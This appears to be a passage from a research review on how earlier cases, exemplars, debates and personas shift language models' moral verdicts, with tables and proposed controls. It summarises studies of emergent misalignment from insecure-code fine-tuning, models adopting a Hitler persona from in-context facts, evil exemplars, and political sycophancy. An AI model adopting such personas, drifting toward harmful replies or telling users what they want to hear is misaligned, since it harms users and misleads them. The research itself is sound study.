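Question order affects some models much more than others. *CAPE* (2025) gave four models personality questions, keeping earlier answers in the conversation, and arranged the questions at random, by trait or in rotation. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo produced stable profiles, as people do. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B were sensitive to the order, especially when all the questions about one trait came together. These models are old, but the difference between them suggests that case-order results from a single model may not apply to others.

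### Ten rounds of debate

Much larger changes appear when the conversation contains arguments. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two opposing statements, had them do something else, and asked again. In debates, two models took opposite sides of a moral dilemma or argued about whether to comply with a risky request. In the persuasion condition, only one model tried to change the other's mind. The same models also read long political texts and answered political questions before and after. This is how often the choice changed:

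| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% |

Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate, but we can't use that result to estimate the effect of ten earlier dilemmas. A debate opponent gives reasons about the same question the model will answer again, and a good reason ought to change a judgment. Push contains no claim about Switch, so the model has to work out for itself whether anything in the first case applies to the second. The researchers also chose topics on which models tend to disagree, and views on those topics are probably easier to change than judgments about a typical dilemma.

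The reading condition has less social pressure than the debates, so it is a closer match for a series of cases. Its effects were smaller in all four models, but the pressure may not account for the whole difference, because the two conditions used different questions. The match is also imperfect because political books, like debates, make arguments.

The effect of length was mixed. Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated beliefs mostly in the early rounds, much like the early plateau in Temkit's data, but their choices when given a task continued to change over ten rounds. A study that records only verdicts could therefore miss a slower change in how a model acts on them. Longer reading of the conservative texts generally led to more change, up to 80,000 tokens, while any change from the progressive texts usually came early.

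### Two arguments in separate messages

The order of arguments can matter even within one dilemma. Tennant and colleagues had a simulated user give a model one argument for an action and one against it, and reversing their order changed the model's advice in 13% to 22% of cases. In some conversations the user gave both arguments in one message, and in others the user gave them in two messages, with the model replying in between. The order had a statistically significant effect on the average advice only when the arguments came in separate messages, where the later argument had more influence in all four models.

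Although this order effect occurs within a single case, it also tests whether a model tries to stay consistent with its earlier replies. In the two-message version, the model has already replied after seeing only one side. If it were trying to stay consistent with that reply, the first argument should have had more influence. Instead, the second argument did, as it did for people in the criminal cases from Poland when they had to give a rating halfway through.

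The models' responses may have been reasonable, because a user who hears advice and then raises an objection may be revealing which way they lean or which consideration matters most to them. Tennant and colleagues mention that the order of the arguments could be such a hint. An experimenter could remove the hint by telling the model in advance that both arguments are coming, in random order.

Giving the arguments in one message instead of two also changed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases. So an experimenter who puts Push and Switch in one message may get a different result from one who waits for a verdict on Push before asking about Switch. A full test would include both formats and both orders.

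## Do earlier cases teach a rule or a character?

Suppose a prompt contains three worked examples, and the answer in each is to save the larger of two groups. According to the in-context learning explanation, a model uses these answers as evidence about how to answer next. It may infer a narrow rule for the task, such as "choose the larger group". Or it may infer a character who would give those answers, such as someone who judges actions by their results, and then answer unrelated questions as that character would.

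Both versions predict the same answer to another rescue case, but they differ on a case that shares no surface features with the examples. One such case is a woman who promised her dying father an expensive funeral and could give the money to a hospital instead. A model that learned the rule about larger groups should give its baseline verdict, because the rule doesn't apply, while a model that learned the character should favour breaking the promise.

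So would a broad principle such as "choose the option with the best results". To tell a principle from a character, an experimenter needs a question that the principle doesn't settle but that people who hold it tend to answer alike. If people who count lives are also less religious than average, a question about life after death would work:

| New question | Narrow rule | Broad principle | Character |
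|---|---|---|---|
| Save three sailors or two? | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| Break the promise and help the hospital? | No shift | Shift | Shift |
| Is there life after death? | No shift | No shift | Shift |

The experiments with supplied verdicts mostly suggest that models learn narrow rules. Some of the models Blandfort and colleagues tested responded to examples about gender by inferring a rule to save fewer people, and the verdicts in Yao and colleagues' refund study mainly affected answers to near-copies of the example cases. Bigelow and colleagues' models did learn to answer like a nihilist or a narcissist, but the examples and the new questions concerned the same trait, so learning a broad principle, rather than a whole character, would have been enough to produce those answers.

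### Characters that the prompt never names

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, offers a general theory that supports the character version. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, whatever the assistant does in training is evidence about what sort of character it is.

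This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also express a wish to harm people in conversations that have nothing to do with code. The broader change disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A helpful assistant would write such code on request, so writing it no longer suggests malice.

Those results come from training, which changes the weights. But Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that traits such as "evil" correspond to patterns of internal activity, and that both training and examples in a prompt can strengthen these patterns. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers.

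A prompt can also evoke a character without naming one. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as questions and answers. After five to ten facts, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The change followed the S-shaped curve given by Bigelow and colleagues' formula, with the halfway point at about six facts. A rule for answering biographical questions would not explain the different answers to unrelated questions, so the facts probably evoked Hitler's character.

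Hitler is an unusually well-documented person, though. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used the same method with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and a generic Victorian spiritualist. They measured how often the same Llama model identified as the persona. They also had another model rate, from 0 to 100, how much its answers to open questions fitted the persona, such as what it would do as ruler of the world:

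| Prompt | Identified as the persona | Fit of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 0% | 5.3 |
| 4 facts | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 10 facts | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 32 facts | 50.4% | 30.4 |
| Explicit description of the persona | 100% | 59.0 |

The averages combine famous figures, which the model adopted 80% to 100% of the time, with obscure ones, which it never adopted. If verdicts worked like biographical facts, three or four examples would rarely be enough to evoke a character, and short few-shot prompts would mostly teach rules. But a verdict may be more informative than a birthplace because it reveals a moral view directly.

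Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the facts worked only because they came from one person's life. They used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents a statement as true. They compared false statements the persona would have believed with false statements the persona would have rejected. With 32 facts about the right person, the probe's score for the believed statements rose by 0.88 relative to the rejected ones. The relative gain was 0.67 with facts shuffled from the other 14 lives and about 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts.

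In Llama, facts that don't describe any single person produced about three-quarters of the effect, and may have done so by priming a generally old-fashioned outlook. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person had a positive effect. The probe didn't start classifying the persona's false beliefs as true in either model. The prompts changed what the models said much more than what they internally represented as true, which suggests role-playing more than a change in beliefs.

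Examples of bad behaviour can also affect a model's replies to unrelated requests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, put eight evil answers in the prompts of four models before ordinary user requests. The models' replies scored 17 out of 100 for evil on average, compared with 50 when the system prompt told them to be evil. This result doesn't clearly favour the view that examples teach a character, because the models could have learned a broad rule such as "answer harmfully".

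The paper's main argument is that fine-tuning on harmful data doesn't create a general evil persona, since the fine-tuned models behaved worst on requests that resembled their training data. The eight examples in the prompt produced no such pattern. But the researchers apparently measured resemblance to the fine-tuning data, not to those examples, so this result can't show whether the examples' influence fades as requests become less similar to them.

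A model can also pick up a habit that doesn't belong to any familiar character. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning on stories about people gave models arbitrary quirks from those stories, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Characters with those quirks are unlikely to have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

### Adding a persona to exemplars

An experimenter can also name the character outright, with a persona such as "You are a utilitarian doctor". In the Bayesian account, the persona changes the odds of each character before the model reads any exemplar, and the exemplars then add evidence:

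$$\text{log-odds of a character}=b+r+\sum_i e_i$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, $r$ is the change due to the persona, and $e_i$ is the evidence from exemplar $i$.

The earlier Bayesian example had two made-up characters. One counts lives and approves of the diversion in Switch 90% of the time, and the other forbids killing and approves 10% of the time. Without a persona, the character who counts lives has a probability of 75%, or log-odds of 1.10. If the persona raises this probability to 95%, or log-odds of 2.94, then $r$ is 1.84.

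Now add exemplars that answer "no" to Push or to similar cases. Each "no" is three times as likely from the character who forbids killing, so it subtracts $\ln 3$, or 1.10. For simplicity, every exemplar counts equally. The table gives the log-odds of the character who counts lives, and then the model's approval of Switch, averaged over both characters:

| Exemplars answering "no" | Without the persona | With the persona |
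|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10, approval 70% | 2.94, approval 86% |
| 1 | 0.00, approval 50% | 1.85, approval 79% |
| 3 | −2.20, approval 18% | −0.35, approval 43% |

It takes one exemplar to make the two characters equally likely without the persona, and between two and three with it. The persona adds the same 1.84 in every row, but it raises approval by 16 points in the first row and 29 in the second. An experimenter who looked only at percentages might conclude that the exemplars had strengthened the persona's effect.

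Real models may not simply add the effects of the persona and the exemplars. If a model treats the persona as an order, exemplars that conflict with it should have little effect. Or the model may take the exemplars as a record of how this doctor answers, and conclude that the doctor is a utilitarian who won't accept killing. The word "doctor" may already suggest a duty not to harm patients.

Testing this requires varying the number of exemplars and whether they agree or conflict with the persona, then running each combination with and without the persona. No published study of moral dilemmas seems to have done this. Blandfort and colleagues tested role-play and exemplars separately, and Bigelow and colleagues combined examples with activation steering instead of a written persona.

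### Personas and moral verdicts

There is more evidence on the effect of personas alone. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), Kim, Kwon and colleagues gave three older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) 10,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should save. The prompts assigned one of 14 personas, in seven opposing pairs such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person".

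For each persona, the researchers calculated how strongly nine features, such as age and social status, affected the choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then combined the nine differences between opposing personas into one distance:

$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(a_i-a'_i\right)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are the effects of feature $i$ under the two personas. Political personas changed GPT-4o's choices the most, with a distance of 0.48. The progressive persona reversed the model's preference for saving people of higher social status. Among the human participants, age and gender made the most difference, and conservatives and progressives made similar choices.

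GPT-4o's choices under the progressive persona were also 1.16 away from those of real progressives, whereas its choices without a persona were 0.85 away from those of people in general. The persona seems to have evoked a stereotype of a progressive. This is compatible with the idea that earlier cases teach a character, because a model can infer a character and be wrong about how such people judge dilemmas. It is also compatible with the model following an instruction to play a progressive and exaggerating the part.

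Personas had a milder effect on everyday conflicts. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 131 relationship disputes from Reddit that had divided human readers. It used 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The models rated who was to blame, from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the others). GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona, and its average stayed below 3 for every group of personas, meaning that on average it still blamed the poster more than the others. Left-wing libertarian personas blamed the poster least and right-wing authoritarian ones most, while social class made no significant difference.

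The researchers then had pairs of disagreeing personas debate for up to five rounds. Authoritarian personas reached agreement less often than libertarian ones and took longer to do so. A persona may therefore change both a model's starting view and how much later arguments shift it. If so, the persona would change the size of each $e_i$ in the formula, and adding a fixed $r$ would not be enough.

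Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated two ways a model's answers can vary. They had 15 models role-play 100 personas and answer a standard 30-item questionnaire on moral values, on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times per persona, and asked it on its own to avoid order effects.

The first measure, robustness, is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated answers to the same question. It ranged from about 3.3 for the least robust models, whose repeated answers typically varied by 0.30 points, to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers typically varied by 0.009 points. The second measure, susceptibility, is the standard deviation of the personas' average answers, and it ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 points.

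"Robustness" here means how steadily a model plays each persona, not how little its answers change between personas. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a model can be very robust in this sense and still change its answers a great deal from one persona to the next.

Differences between companies' model families explained 96% of the variation in robustness, and Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on post-training. They attribute susceptibility mainly to pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. That would fit the theory that models learn their characters in pre-training. But family also explained 54% of the variation in susceptibility. With only 15 models, the lack of statistical significance for that result is only weak evidence that post-training doesn't affect susceptibility.

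### "You are a poor person"

Blandfort and colleagues tested a role-play cue as well as exemplars. In triage, the cue "You are a poor person" was meant to favour saving poor people, and "You are a rich person" to favour saving rich people. The cue moved choices by 1.52 in log-odds on average, almost exactly as much as three exemplars did (1.51). A shift of that size would raise the probability of a choice from 50% to 82%. Only 5% of the role-play cue's significant effects backfired, the lowest rate of any cue.

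However, reasoning strengthened the effect of exemplars and weakened the effects of role-play and the other cues that apply social pressure. If a persona and exemplars were simply two sources of evidence about the same character, reasoning should have changed their effects in the same direction.

One possible reason is that these personas specify an identity but no moral view. A model that reasons can conclude that being poor doesn't justify saving the poor. The persona "You are a utilitarian doctor" includes a moral standard, so reasoning might strengthen its effect.

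On BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, role-play was the weakest cue, at 0.26. This makes sense if the model answers as a character. An elderly person might well prefer to save the elderly, but wouldn't know from their own age whether a particular grandmother struggled with her phone.

The effect can also depend on which identity the prompt assigns. Without reasoning, Grok had no clear preference between saving men and saving women. Telling it that it was male didn't change this, but telling it that it was female led it to save the women 99% of the time. If Grok had been following a general rule of favouring its own group, telling it that it was male would have led it to favour the men.

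The cue replaced the usual system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", so some of the shift from the baseline may come from losing that sentence. A better baseline would be an irrelevant persona, such as "You are a tall person".

### An instruction, a set of words or a hint

A persona could change a verdict without the model inferring a character who then governs its answers. It might follow the persona as an instruction, the words might prime related ideas, or the persona might signal what the user wants to hear. Different controls can test these alternatives:

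| Alternative | Control | Expected result if the alternative is right | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Suggest the character through facts, without naming it | No shift | Berczi and colleagues and Sturgeon and colleagues, without dilemmas |
| Priming by words | "A utilitarian doctor is waiting outside" | Same shift as "You are a utilitarian doctor" | Sturgeon and colleagues' shuffled facts |
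| Hint about the user | "I am a utilitarian doctor" | At least as large a shift | Blandfort and colleagues' user-preference cue |

The control for instructions has the clearest result so far. Models can adopt a character without being told to, so following instructions can't be the whole explanation, at least when the character is a well-known person. It may still explain most of the effect of explicit personas, which were far more effective than facts in Sturgeon and colleagues' study. An experimenter could test this further by asking for a verdict in character and then saying, "Now give your own view". If the persona works only as an instruction, the second verdict should return to the baseline.

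Priming by words is harder to rule out. The shuffled facts suggest that it, or something like it, contributes a lot in Llama. On BBQ, however, a rumour that the answer usually involves elderly people moved choices by 0.70, compared with 0.26 for role-play. Both cues name the group, so naming it isn't enough to produce the larger effect.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the shifts under political personas could be a form of political sycophancy, in which the model gives answers likely to please the user. Their prompts never described the user's politics, so their study can't test this. In Blandfort and colleagues' audit, a user's stated preference had less effect than role-play in triage (1.11 against 1.52) but more on BBQ (0.71 against 0.26). If role-play were only an indirect way of stating a preference, it should have had less effect in both. But "I would prefer to save the poor" and "You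 are a poor person" differ in more than whom they describe. Changing only "You are" to "I am" would be a fairer test, and nobody seems to have done it with dilemmas.

An experimenter could adapt to exemplars the method that stopped training on insecure code from making a model broadly malicious. One prompt would contain three rescues that save the larger group. Another would add a sentence before them: "In this exercise, always save the larger group." Both would end with the promise to the dying father, presented as a separate question. The added sentence explains the three answers, so they are no longer much evidence of the character of whoever gave them. If the model inferred a character from the exemplars, it should favour breaking the promise more often with the first prompt than with the second. If it learned only the narrow rule, its verdict on the promise should stay at the baseline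 with both.
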